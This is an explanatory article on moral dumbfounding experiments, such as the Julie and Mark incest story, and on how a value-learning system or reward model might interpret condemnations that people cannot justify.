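# Moral dumbfounding and what a value learner should infer from unexplained condemnation

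## Condemnation without reasons, and why it matters to a system that learns values

Moral dumbfounding is when a person keeps a moral judgment despite being unable to give a reason for it. Psychologists study it with short stories about forbidden acts that hurt nobody. In the best known of these, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, are travelling in France on their summer holiday from college. Alone one night in a cabin near the beach, they decide it would be interesting and fun to have sex. Julie already takes birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom as well. Both enjoy it, but they decide not to do it again. They keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer. The reader then has to say whether what they did was OK.

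In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) described how people usually respond to the story. Most say at once that what the siblings did was wrong, and only then look for a reason. They bring up inbreeding, but the siblings used two forms of contraception. They say the siblings will suffer emotionally, but in the story they don't. In Tamler Sommers's interview *Jonathan Haidt* (2005), Haidt remarked that people never take back their verdict when reminded of such details. They ask for a moment to think and look for another reason. When they run out of reasons, many say that they can't explain it and just know that it's wrong.

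Some people laugh with embarrassment when they reach this point. Others are at ease, and Scott Murphy, the student who ran the interviews, called them "comfortably dumbfounded". The original definition required a person to be both stubborn and puzzled, which would exclude the comfortable ones. In *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, the psychologist Cillian McHugh (2018) treats stubbornness and puzzlement as by-products and counts people as dumbfounded if they keep the judgment but have no reasons to offer for it.

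The interviews reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) started a dispute among psychologists about what lies behind the verdict. The same question arises for anyone who builds a system that learns people's values from what they choose, rate and condemn. The system's data will include verdicts like this one. If the people who gave them cannot explain them, the system or its designer has to, and the explanation chosen affects what the system does next.

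### How the stories close off harm

Julie and Mark's story is a harmless taboo scenario, a story of a forbidden act written so that nobody in it suffers harm, deception or coercion. Almost every clause rules out an objection. The contraception deals with birth defects, the joint decision with coercion, and the secrecy with scandal and the parents' distress. They decide not to repeat it, so no affair follows. The remark that they feel closer deals with damage to the relationship. It is also a stipulation of harmlessness, which is a statement, in the story or by the interviewer, that no harm has occurred or will occur. Interviewers usually repeat the stipulation aloud. In the prompts McHugh prepared for his own interviews, the interviewer asks the participant to accept that the siblings are consenting adults and to concede that nobody else was affected.

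A second story concerns Jennifer, a research assistant in a medical school's pathology lab, which prepares donated bodies for anatomy teaching. She is a vegetarian because she thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. One night she sees a body that the lab will discard the next day, thinks it irrational to waste edible meat, cuts off a piece, and cooks it at home. The person had died of a heart attack and she cooks the flesh thoroughly, so she neither kills anyone nor risks disease, and the students lose nothing because the body was about to be cremated. The original text leaves open the objection that the donors gave their bodies to science, and eating them is not a scientific use. In McHugh's revised version, they donate their bodies for the general use of the lab's researchers, who may dispose of severed pieces as they see fit. This small change illustrates how hard it is to remove every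 possible wrong from a story.

*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) contains two older scenarios. In one, a car kills a family's dog in front of their house. They have heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cut up the body, cook it and eat it for dinner. The family did not kill the dog, so they can't be condemned for cruelty. The version in Haidt's later book *The Righteous Mind*, reproduced in Love of All Wisdom's *is it wrong to eat your dead dog* (2017), adds that nobody saw them do it, so no neighbour could have been shocked. In the other, a woman clearing out her closet finds her old national flag, no longer wants it, cuts it up, and cleans her bathroom with the rags. This story rules out harm mainly by making the act private. Haidt and colleagues pointed out that earlier research on disrespect had always used public acts.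 Burning a flag in the street upsets onlookers, so a person who cares only about harm can condemn it, but that objection doesn't apply to the woman because nobody sees her.

Jennifer's story includes an explicit assurance that there was no risk of disease, but readers can choose not to believe it. The 1993 dog and flag stories contain no such assurance, so readers have to notice for themselves that nobody gets hurt. The interviewers then asked them whether anyone did.

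### What a value learner does with a verdict

A value learner is a system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or judgments. Values cannot be observed directly, so the designer gives the system a model of how values produce behaviour, and the system uses it to infer which values best explain the behaviour it observes. People make similar inferences about each other. A colleague who takes the stairs instead of the lift every morning may like the exercise, be afraid of lifts, or believe that this one is out of order. Each explanation fits the behaviour, so what an observer concludes depends on the assumptions he already holds.

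Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that formalizes this procedure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function (a rule that scores what happens) and the system learns to act so that the score is high. The inverse version starts with the actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them, which requires an assumption about how the two are connected. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the standard models treat people as "(noisily) optimal", meaning that they mostly do what serves their preferences best, with some random slips.

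Developers of chatbots rely on a related device, the reward model. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such comparisons, a neural network learns to give higher scores to the answers people tend to prefer. In the usual version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted share of raters who will choose the higher-scoring answer, about 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Suppose that raters mark down an answer that calls Julie and Mark's night harmless. Its score falls by the same amount whether the raters were worried about the siblings, held the act to be wrong in itself, or were just disgusted, so the score doesn't show which reason they had.

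More data may not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out how two different reward functions can lead to exactly the same best behaviour, in which case no amount of observing that behaviour will tell them apart. This is called a failure of identifiability, and whether it does any damage depends on what the system is for. A system that only has to imitate people, or predict that most of them will condemn Julie and Mark, doesn't need to infer their real preferences. A system that has to act for people in situations nobody has rated does need to, because explanations that fit the same data can call for different actions there.

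### Three readings of one verdict

*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015), a critique of the dumbfounding research, opens with a story that illustrates what might lie behind an unexplained refusal. Cassie eats only dolphin-free tuna. Her colleague Bernie offers her a can without a dolphin-free label, explaining that he has looked into the brand and that it contains skipjack, a fish that dolphins don't associate with. Cassie seems to follow the argument but still declines. She may have an unstated rule against taking gifts from colleagues, or she may doubt Bernie's research. But if dolphins are her only concern and she trusts him completely, her only basis for refusing is that the can doesn't feel right.

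Someone who condemns a harmless taboo act and can't say why may be in any of Cassie's positions. On the **error reading**, the condemnation comes from random noise or a systematic bias, not from anything the person values. On the **harm-belief reading**, it comes from a belief, stated or not, that someone is or may be harmed. On the **terminal-value reading**, the person thinks the act is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences ("terminal" means that the objection serves no further end).

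Developers might train an assistant on many people's verdicts about the dog story, nearly all condemning and few explained. A real family might then tell the assistant that a car killed their dog this morning and ask how to cook the dog.

If the error reading is right, the assistant should ignore the verdicts and answer as it would a question about venison. If the harm-belief reading is right, the verdicts are warnings about possible harm, and the assistant should check them. The dog may have been on medication that would make the meat unsafe, or a child in the house may be miserable about this next week. A story can simply stipulate that there is no such harm, but here somebody has to find out. If the worries turn out to be unfounded, the condemnation no longer holds by the standards of the people who made it. If the terminal-value reading is right, checking for harm can't remove the condemnation,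 because those people object to eating a companion, which is what the family proposes to do. The assistant should then count the verdicts against helping even though nobody will be hurt.

How much these condemnations should count is another question. A person can think an act is wrong and also think it is nobody else's business, which is why Haidt and colleagues asked separately whether the actor should be "stopped or punished".

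Mistakes in either direction do harm. A learner that takes a value for an error will override something people care about and treat the change as a correction to the data. It may also end up enforcing a prejudice if it takes an error for a value. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Haidt and colleagues discuss, used the name "legal moralism" for laws that aim to prevent "sinful" acts whether or not they are harmful, such as bans on private homosexual sex between consenting adults. He thought such laws illegitimate. Confusing a harm belief with a terminal value also does damage, because the learner will either keep up a prohibition after the danger has gone or offer reassurance to people whom no reassurance could satisfy.

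Haidt holds that moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition and that reasoning follows, so a person asked for reasons behaves like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. He was explicit that this describes how people arrive at moral judgments and leaves open how they ought to. His theory therefore doesn't show that unexplained condemnation is an error, since a verdict reached quickly and without argument can still express what someone cares about. But it does cast doubt on the use of stated reasons as evidence. If people put their reasons together afterwards, a learner that takes them at face value will decide that the objection to Julie and Mark is about birth defects, and will expect it to disappear if they use contraception.

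### Noise, bias and mixtures

The error reading covers both noise and bias, and a learner can deal with noise much more easily. Noise varies at random from one answer to the next, as when a participant misreads a line, clicks the wrong box, or is in a harsh mood. Bias pushes many answers in the same direction. If disgust makes people rate incest as worse than their own values imply, it does so consistently for most of them.

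Suppose people rate an act from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (very good), and the right answer by their own values is 0. If their ratings contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of *n* ratings has a typical error of 2/√*n*, or 0.2 points for 100 raters and 0.02 for 10,000. If disgust also lowers every rating by 1.5 points, the average settles at −1.5, and a larger sample only makes the learner more confident in the wrong number.

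The standard assumption of noisy optimality is that people's judgments reflect their values, apart from random errors. Random error can't explain a condemnation that thousands of people share. If the learner also assumes its raters believed the story's claim that no one was harmed, it can't attribute the condemnation to expected harm either. It will therefore conclude that the condemnation expresses a terminal value, even though no one has weighed that reading against the alternatives.

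Designers can build value learners that account for false beliefs and temptation. The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this by inferring people's preferences, beliefs and biases together from sequences of choices in a simple grid world. Even there, a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences. The model represents temptation mathematically as hyperbolic discounting, which gives outsized weight to near-term rewards. To treat disgust the same way, a designer would need an equally precise account of how it distorts moral ratings, and psychologists disagree about whether disgust causes unexplained condemnation at all.

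Different readings may also be true of different people. Of three people who condemn Julie and Mark, one may expect the relationship to sour, another may hold that siblings must never do this, and the third may be voicing a reaction that she would disown after an hour's thought. A single score fitted to all three would not describe any of them accurately. More than one reading can also be true of the same person. Someone's score of −4 might consist of two points of worry about the siblings and two points of objection to incest as such. If an interviewer convinces her that the siblings are fine, she moves to −2, and she will seem stubborn to him if he believes he has answered her only reason.

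## How the dumbfounding interview works and how often people are dumbfounded

For almost two decades, the evidence for moral dumbfounding consisted of one set of interviews with about thirty undergraduates in Virginia, which Björklund and colleagues wrote up in 2000. Psychologists usually call the report unpublished because it never went through peer review, though Lund University lists it in its psychology department's report series. According to McHugh, Haidt described it in the foreword as a "description of an interesting phenomenon" and gave this as a reason for not submitting it to a journal.

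### Five tasks and a devil's advocate

Each student worked through five tasks. One was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had used it to study moral reasoning. The researchers chose it as a case that people would reason about, because a life and a theft are both easy to argue over. Two other tasks were the stories of Julie and Mark and of Jennifer, which the researchers expected people to judge by intuition.

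The remaining two tasks were offers that the student could accept or refuse. In one, the experimenter, Scott Murphy, offered a drink into which he had dipped a sterilised cockroach. In the other, he offered two dollars for signing a paper that sold him the student's soul after the student's death. A note at the bottom said that this was not a legal or binding contract. Neither task is a moral question, but as in the taboo stories, the obvious reason for refusing doesn't apply, since the cockroach is clean and the contract is void.

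After the student gave a verdict or a decision, the experimenter played devil's advocate. The researchers filmed these discussions. After each one, the student filled in a short questionnaire about how confident they were in their judgment and how much they had relied on reason and on gut feeling.

The researchers then looked for signs of dumbfounding in the recordings and questionnaires. They noted when students admitted to having no reason, made unsupported declarations such as "It's just wrong", said "I don't know", or abandoned an argument they had started. They also looked at how confused students were and how much they attributed their judgment to gut feeling. They considered the admissions the clearest evidence, but didn't specify which signs a student had to show to count as dumbfounded. They therefore reported how often each behaviour occurred in each task, but not how often students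 were dumbfounded. Students made the fewest unsupported declarations about Heinz and significantly more about Julie and Mark.

This comparison has a flaw besides the small sample. As McHugh points out, the students mostly approved of what Heinz did and mostly condemned the siblings and Jennifer. People may find it easier to defend an approval than a condemnation, or the reverse, whatever the story is about.

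### The same interview in Limerick

McHugh repeated the interviews with 31 students and alumni of Mary Immaculate College and the University of Limerick in Ireland. He wanted every participant to defend a condemnation, so he added a line to the Heinz story in which the druggist has Heinz arrested and charged. The interviews then turned to the druggist, who most people thought was in the wrong. McHugh also dropped the cockroach and soul tasks and added a trolley problem, in which Paul pushes a large man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

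McHugh counted people as dumbfounded if they admitted to having no reason, or if they made an unsupported declaration and could add nothing when he questioned it. By this standard, 22 of the 31 participants were dumbfounded at least once. Julie and Mark's story dumbfounded 18 of them, Jennifer's 11, the trolley problem three, and the Heinz story nobody. Twenty people still condemned Julie and Mark at the end of the discussion, and only two of them could give a reason.

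These results support the original claim that harmless taboo scenarios are especially hard to argue about, and they avoid the flaw in the Heinz comparison. However, McHugh coded the videos himself, knowing what he hoped to find. He did use a written codebook and ask others about ambiguous remarks.

The recordings also show how people behave when they run out of reasons. Dumbfounded participants laughed 2.8 times a minute on average, compared with 1.2 times for participants who gave reasons. They smiled for 32% of the discussion rather than 16%, and were silent for 14% of it rather than 9%. They were no slower to reach their first verdict. The extra laughter could come from embarrassment at having nothing to say, but it could also come from the topic. Eighteen of the 32 dumbfounded responses were about incest, compared with two of the 59 responses that included reasons, and people may laugh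 more when a stranger asks them about siblings having sex, whether or not they can defend their view.

### Replacing the interviewer with a slide

An interviewer can talk to only one person at a time, and participants may give in out of politeness. McHugh and three colleagues therefore developed a computerized version of the interview, which they published with the Limerick interviews in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure and described it in detail.

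A participant reads a story, rates the behaviour from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right), and says how confident they are in that rating. They then receive three counterarguments, one at a time. For the Julie and Mark story, these concern contraception, consent and the lack of any effect on others. After each counterargument, the participant says whether they still think the behaviour is wrong and whether they have a reason.

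Then comes what the researchers call the critical slide. It defends the behaviour one last time, asks how there could be anything wrong with it, and offers three answers in random order:

- "There is nothing wrong."
- "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason."
- "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason."

Participants who pick the last answer have to type their reason. Those who pick the second admit having no reason, and the researchers count them as dumbfounded. Participants then rate the behaviour again.

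The wording of the second answer greatly affects how many people are counted as dumbfounded. In their first computerised study, the researchers instead offered an unsupported declaration that the act is just wrong, and for every story a high proportion of participants chose it. That answer is too easy to agree with, because a person with several good reasons for condemning an act may also think it's just wrong. When the researchers replaced the declaration with the admission, the rate of dumbfounding was 20% in a sample of college students and 16% among workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

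They then read the reasons people had typed and also counted as dumbfounded anyone who had only restated the verdict, such as "because it's incest". This raised the rates to 32% and 24%. The additional 12 and 8 percentage points came from people who had said they could provide a valid reason.

Whether to count these people depends partly on which of the three readings applies to them. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark by mistake might write "because it's incest" for lack of a better reason, but someone who holds that incest is wrong in itself would write the same words as their whole reason. Royzman and colleagues raised a similar objection, arguing that such answers can express a norm. McHugh and colleagues counted only admissions in their 2023 studies, partly to avoid this dispute. If a value learner's designer used the broader count to measure error, they would count people who had stated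 a terminal value as mistaken.

The narrower count may miss people too. Few people like to admit that they can't justify their judgment, so some will claim to have a reason and hope to think of one, and on a computer nobody challenges what they type. In the Limerick interviews, where an interviewer did challenge participants, 10 of the 31 (32%) admitted to having no reason for condemning Julie and Mark, and another eight could only make unsupported declarations. In later computerised studies of the same story, between 17% and 19% of participants selected the answer admitting that they had no reason. The studies involved different people, so the presence of an interviewer may not account for the whole difference.

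| Study and measure | Rate of dumbfounding |
|---|---|
| Limerick interviews, admissions only | 17% |
| Limerick interviews, unsupported declarations only | 9% |
| Computer, college sample, admissions only | 20% |
| Computer, college sample, with typed declarations | 32% |
| Computer, MTurk sample, admissions only | 16% |
| Computer, MTurk sample, with typed declarations | 24% |

The interview percentages in this table are shares of all 124 discussions, four for each participant. They are low compared with the share of participants who were dumbfounded at least once (22 of 31) because they include the druggist and trolley discussions, in which hardly anyone was dumbfounded.

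### Participants in China, India and the Middle East

Until 2023, all participants in published studies of dumbfounding lived in the West. McHugh and colleagues then gave the computerised task to students at Luoyang Normal University in China, to Indian adults, and to a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The first two groups read about Heinz, the trolley, Julie and Mark, and Jennifer. At least one of these stories dumbfounded 21 of 42 Chinese participants and 89 of 181 Indian participants. Another 123 Chinese students read only about Jennifer, and 47 of them said she was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason.

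For the third group, the researchers thought that incest and cannibalism might cause offence, so they replaced those stories with two milder ones. In one, a family eats its dead dog, and in the other, a man breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. In this group, 99 of 253 people were dumbfounded at least once. That figure is probably too low, because many participants didn't finish all four stories and so had fewer chances to be dumbfounded.

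The table below shows the percentage of each group who chose the admission, first among everyone who answered the critical slide and then among those who chose either of the two answers beginning "It's wrong". The second percentage is calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Story | Admissions | Share of all who answered | Share of those answering "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (42 people) | Jennifer | 13 | 31% | 35% |
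| | Trolley | 9 | 21% | 29% |
| | Heinz | 8 | 19% | 29% |
| | Julie and Mark | 7 | 17% | 30% |
| China (123 people) | Jennifer | 47 | 38% | 45% |
| India | Trolley | 47 | 26% | 34% |
| | Jennifer | 44 | 24% | 30% |
| | Julie and Mark | 33 | 18% | 30% |
| | Heinz | 20 | 11% | 15% |
| Mainly Middle East and North Africa | Trolley | 48 | 23% | 28% |
| | Dog | 41 | 19% | 24% |
| | Heinz | 30 | 14% | 20% |
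| | Broken promise | 22 | 10% | 33% |

The last column is more useful to a value learner than the one before it, because the learner has to explain condemnations and the last column counts only people who condemned the act. For example, only 10% of those who answered about the broken promise were dumbfounded, the lowest rate in the table, because most people didn't mind what the son did. Of those who did mind, a third couldn't say why.

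In almost every row, a clear majority of the people who condemned the act said they had a reason. The researchers didn't code the reasons people typed in these studies, so some reasons may have been as weak as "because it's incest".

The groups are also less varied than their nationalities suggest. The researchers recruited them through universities or among graduates, and the Indian and Middle Eastern participants took the survey in English. McHugh and colleagues note that people tend to judge moral dilemmas more by consequences when using a foreign language, which could have led more of these participants to decide that nothing was wrong. How individualist or collectivist each person was did little to predict who would be dumbfounded. In India, this measure and a questionnaire about meaning in life together accounted for about 7% of the variation.

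### Religious belief

The counterarguments in the computerised task are all about harm and consent. A religious participant may object to what Julie and Mark did on grounds these arguments don't address, such as purity or God's law, so they might be harder to dumbfound. Henderson (2024), in *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, tested this with 116 people in New Zealand, who read about Julie and Mark, the dog, and a broken promise to a dying mother.

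Nobody has yet shown that religious people are generally easier or harder to dumbfound. For Julie and Mark, each additional point on a five-point scale of religiosity was associated with about 35% lower odds of being dumbfounded, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 61% lower to 7% higher, so the data are also compatible with no effect. For the other two stories, the estimated odds rose with religiosity, but these estimates were no more conclusive. McHugh had found no correlation in Limerick, though with 31 people he could only have detected a strong one. Henderson cites an earlier study by Haidt and Hersh, in which American conservatives were dumbfounded more often than liberals by stories about unusual or taboo sex.

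In Henderson's study, the rate of dumbfounding depended heavily on how it was measured. Counted mainly by who chose to admit having no reason, 15 of 116 participants (13%) were dumbfounded by Julie and Mark. When three researchers reviewed the reasons people had given and also counted anyone whose reason was a logical fallacy, the number rose to 60 (52%). Many of the additional people had argued in a circle. But Henderson also treated an appeal to social norms as a fallacy, and a person who says that society forbids incest has given a reason, even if it's a poor one. When Henderson instead excluded everyone who expected the siblings to suffer some bad consequence, the number fell to zero. That exclusion assumes that anyone who expects harm condemns the act because of it.

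Recoding the answers removed the link between religiosity and dumbfounding over incest. Henderson suggests that religious participants were more confident that they had a reason but no better at producing one. If so, a value learner that relies on people's reports of whether they have reasons will also measure their confidence.

Participants who had no reason for condemning Julie and Mark were also more likely than others to have none for condemning the family or the son. Some people may be more willing to admit that they can't explain their verdicts. A learner should therefore not treat four unexplained verdicts from one person as four independent pieces of evidence about the acts.

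### Dumbfounding over acts that do harm

In India, more people were dumbfounded by the trolley problem (26%) than by Julie and Mark (18%). The trolley problem involves pushing a man off a bridge to his death, so anyone who condemns it has an obvious reason to give. If people can be dumbfounded even here, their failure to give a reason doesn't show that harm plays no part in their judgment.

Part of the 26% may arise because the critical slide has no answer for undecided participants. Someone torn about Paul may choose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" because it sounds the least certain. The published counts suggest that something like this happened. Of the 181 Indian participants, 140 chose one of the two answers that called the push wrong, but only 123 rated it as wrong immediately afterwards. At least 17 people therefore called it wrong on the slide and then rated it as neutral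 or right, which isn't dumbfounding because they didn't keep their judgment.

The counts don't show how many of the 17 had admitted to having no reason. Even if all of them had, 30 of the 47 dumbfounded participants would remain, or 17% of the whole group. The gap was much larger in the mainly Middle Eastern and North African group, where 174 people called the push wrong on the slide and only 130 rated it wrong afterwards. As few as four of that group's 48 admissions may therefore have come from people who still rated it wrong. In the second Chinese group, the number who called Jennifer wrong also fell, from 104 on the slide to 80 afterwards. For Julie and Mark in India, both figures were 109.

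The Indian result is therefore the best evidence that a harmful act can dumbfound people, and the three people in Limerick dumbfounded by the trolley case add a little to it. The Heinz story also produced admissions in all three 2023 groups, although it dumbfounded nobody in Limerick. McHugh and colleagues see these results as support for their theory that people learn to sort acts into right and wrong without necessarily learning why.

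A simpler explanation is that participants who say "I can't think of a reason" mean that they can't think of one that hasn't already been answered. Before the critical slide, they read three arguments in defence of the act. Somebody who objected that Paul killed a man has probably been reminded that he saved five others. That person may still care about the man's death but no longer think of it as an answer to the question on the screen.

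Suppose a designer adopts the error reading and discards every condemnation that people can't defend. In the Indian data, this would remove 33 of the 109 condemnations of Julie and Mark and 47 of the 140 condemnations of pushing a man to his death, a slightly larger share. Few designers would want a system to take killing less seriously because some people who object to it can't defend their objection.

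A designer who assumes that unexplained condemnations express terminal values would have the opposite problem. The system would record an objection to pushing people off bridges that is unrelated to whether the fall kills them. It might then rate the push as equally wrong even if there were a safety net below.

### People who change their verdict

Some people who condemn an act at first stop condemning it after hearing the counterarguments. In Limerick, 26 participants first said that Julie and Mark had done wrong, and five said that it was OK. By the end, 20 condemned them and 11 approved, so at least six people had changed their judgment. For Jennifer, approvals rose only from six to eight.

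On a computer, verdicts seem to move less. In India, 66 people at first rated Julie and Mark's behaviour as neutral or right, and 72 later chose "There is nothing wrong". At least six of the 115 people who had first condemned it must therefore have switched, and more may have if others moved in the opposite direction. The average rating rose from 2.6 to 2.9 on the seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. In New Zealand, where 7 meant "very wrong", the average went from 5.70 to 5.63. In the 2023 studies, verdicts moved most clearly on the broken promise, which people judged more leniently after the counterarguments. Its average rating rose from 3.9 to 4.4.

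People who change their verdict show a value learner what their condemnation depended on. If a woman condemns Julie and Mark, hears that they used two forms of contraception, and then says they did nothing wrong, she was probably worried about a pregnancy, which fits the harm-belief reading but not the terminal-value reading. But she may have given way because the interviewer seemed to want her to. In Limerick, where the interviewer sat in the same room, at least 23% of those who had condemned the siblings changed their minds, compared with at least 5% in India, where participants faced only a screen. Social pressure would produce a difference in that direction, but so would an interviewer who explains the arguments better than a slide does.

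A learner can only use these changes if its data include them. Most ratings that developers collect are single verdicts, taken before anyone has raised an objection. In Limerick, 26 people condemned Julie and Mark in their first answers and 20 in their last. A learner trained on only one of these sets would have no record that six people had withdrawn their verdict, or of which argument had persuaded them. To preserve that information, the designer has to keep each person's answers together and in order. McHugh and colleagues have published the individual responses from their 2023 studies, so a researcher could trace which participants changed their answer and after which counterargument.

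## Whether people accept that the act was harmless

The dumbfounding interview relies on participants accepting the story as told. Suppose a woman condemns Julie and Mark because she thinks sleeping together will damage their relationship, and the interviewer reminds her that they feel closer than before. If she believes him, she no longer has that reason to condemn them. But she may think that siblings who sleep together will regret it sooner or later, no matter how the story is written. In that case she still has her reason, and it isn't stubborn of her to keep her verdict.

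Royzman and colleagues suspected that most people, like the woman who doesn't believe the interviewer, doubt that the act was harmless. They tested this with a credulity check, a question asking whether the participant believes the stipulation of harmlessness. They put it to three groups of students: one that had not been asked any moral questions, one at the end of a dumbfounding interview, and one four weeks after giving a verdict.

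### Belief in the story before any moral question

In the first study, 24 undergraduates read about Julie and Mark during a break in a social psychology class. The researchers did not ask whether the siblings' behaviour was OK, so the students had no stated verdict to defend. The students then rated how believable four claims were, given the facts of the story, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

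| Claim | Average believability |
|---|---|
| The siblings will keep the night a secret | 83 |
| They will never have sex again | 37 |
| It will not damage their relationship or how they feel about each other | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

The students believed that the siblings kept the night secret but doubted the other claims. Sixteen of the 24 gave at least one claim a score of 10 or less, and nobody gave all four a score above 40. The researchers also asked the students what effect such a night would have on the siblings' lives in the real world, and how sure they were of their answer. On a scale from −100 (certainly bad) to +100 (certainly good), the average answer was −68.

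Royzman and colleagues think that readers fill in a story with what they know about real life and find it hard to set that knowledge aside when asked. They cite an experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), who gave people made-up cases suggesting that risk-takers make better or worse firefighters. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, but most went on judging as if the link were real. A reader who has always thought that incest wrecks families may likewise find it hard to accept that it did Julie and Mark no harm.

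The claim with the lowest score in the table, that nobody would suffer any bad consequences, is so sweeping that a student could doubt it without expecting anything serious. One awkward family dinner would make it false. The claim about the relationship is a better guide to whether people expect real damage, and the students doubted it almost as much. But nobody in this study judged whether the act was wrong, so the study can't show whether people who doubt the story are the ones who condemn the act.

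### What the interview changed

For the second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students one at a time, using a procedure modelled on the original Virginia interviews by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy. They added to the story that the siblings had no regrets, to rule out harm a little more firmly. Students who condemned the siblings could choose any number of reasons from a printed list, which included harm that will happen to the siblings or to people close to them, harm that could have happened to either group, and the dangers of inbreeding. They could also add their own reasons, and could choose an option saying that they had no strong reason at this point but just felt that it was wrong.

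Twenty-one of the 28 said that it was not OK. The interviewer then recited a prepared speech about consent, contraception, privacy and enjoyment, ending with the claim that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their verdict. When he asked for reasons again, he told the students to keep in mind that there was no harm. The average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 ended up declaring that they had no strong reason. (Two of the 15 had declared this at the start and never heard the speech.)

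An observer who stopped before the credulity check, on the last page of the students' booklets, would have reported a lot of dumbfounding. In that check, none of the 21 students could believe that there would be no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that the relationship would be unaffected. The researchers then asked 17 of them why they had dropped their harm-based reasons if they still expected harm. All 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped them. About a third couldn't explain why they had, and most of the others said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

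Royzman and colleagues conclude that the interview hardly changed what the students believed but greatly changed what they were willing to say. A physics student told to ignore friction will leave it out of her answer but still believe it exists. Similarly, someone told that harm is ruled out may take this as a rule of the conversation. Repeating the worry to the interviewer, who is in charge, would seem uncooperative or slow. The researchers compare the resulting admission to a false confession made to a detective.

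The students even gave up reasons that the interviewer hadn't argued against. Before the speech, 17 of them had offered at least one reason that still applies if nobody got hurt, either that the siblings could have caused harm or that incest breaks a moral rule. Fifteen of the 17 then dropped at least one such reason, and 13 said they had no strong reason. This could be because they were following the direction of the conversation, or because some of them had picked reasons from the list without caring much about them.

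There are other grounds for caution. The figure of 15 out of 21 isn't comparable with the rates from computerised studies, because people can more easily agree that they have no *strong* reason than that they can't think of any. The credulity check also came after the interviewer had disputed the students' verdicts, and some may have predicted harm to defend themselves. Five of the seven students who thought the siblings' behaviour was OK also expected bad consequences, so that expectation didn't always lead to condemnation. The relationship question separated the two groups better, since only one of those seven expected the relationship to suffer, compared with 19 of the 21 who condemned the behaviour.

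A value learner trained on these interviews without the last page could easily infer, wrongly, that harm had nothing to do with people's verdicts. Its data would show 21 people who were told there was no harm, kept their verdicts, and mostly had no reasons left to give.

### From 53 students to one

The third study was an attempt to count the people who really had no reason. Fifty-three students filled in three surveys over a semester. In the first, they said whether Julie and Mark's behaviour was OK and why. Four weeks later, they answered the credulity check and chose between two statements: that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone, or that it is inherently wrong even if it harms nobody. Two weeks after that, the third survey measured disgust, political views and a few other traits.

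Of the 53 students, 68% said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK. 60% couldn't believe the story's assurance that the relationship would be unaffected, and 68% couldn't believe its assurance that there would be no bad consequences. The researchers set aside everyone who rejected either assurance or who had called norm violations inherently wrong, because expected harm and inherent wrongness were both reasons to condemn the act. This left 14 students who by their own account had no grounds for condemning Julie and Mark, and ten of these students hadn't condemned the pair.

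The researchers interviewed the remaining four. They showed each student a summary of their earlier answers, invited them to revise any of them, and pointed out the inconsistency if the student didn't notice it. One woman withdrew her condemnation. Another kept it and gave up the principle that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. One man explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, and that he himself didn't disapprove. The other man admitted that his answers were inconsistent but changed none of them. Royzman and colleagues counted him as the only dumbfounded person in the sample, a rate of 1.9%.

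These four interviews are too few to generalise from, but they show how differently a value learner would have to treat four identical answers. The first woman disowned her verdict on reflection, which fits the error reading. The second believed an act can be wrong without harming anyone, which is closer to the terminal-value reading. The first man was not reporting his own values, and only the last man's verdict remained unexplained.

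The four-week gap makes it less likely that students predicted harm merely to back up a verdict they had just given. The researchers also measured how much each student liked to appear consistent and to make a good impression, and neither trait was significantly related to doubting the story. However, the gap can't rule out that people expect harm because the act already strikes them as wrong, and Royzman and colleagues accept that this could have happened in their interviews. They reply that a belief can be sincere, and can serve as a reason, wherever it came from.

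The researchers also compared expected harm with disgust, which should drive the verdict if Haidt's account is right. Each predicted condemnation on its own. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, doubts about the relationship still predicted condemnation, but disgust no longer did so significantly. The way they measured disgust weakens this evidence against its role. The students reported their disgust six weeks after giving their verdicts, and the questions were about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, which people may not experience even when they find incest disgusting.

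The three studies together involved only 105 students, all taking a psychology course. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that larger and more varied samples might give different results. The studies also used only the story of Julie and Mark. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy predicted more dumbfounding over harmless acts than over harmful ones, and testing this prediction would require a credulity check for stories of both kinds.

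### Endorsing a reason and relying on it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), accept that people will endorse a reason if someone offers it to them, but argue that this doesn't show their judgment was based on it. In their example, John suggests a swim to his friend Pat, who says no because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have filled the place with people anyway, and Pat agrees enthusiastically. If a researcher later gave Pat a list of reasons, he might well tick the one about the crowd, even though it had played no part in his decision.

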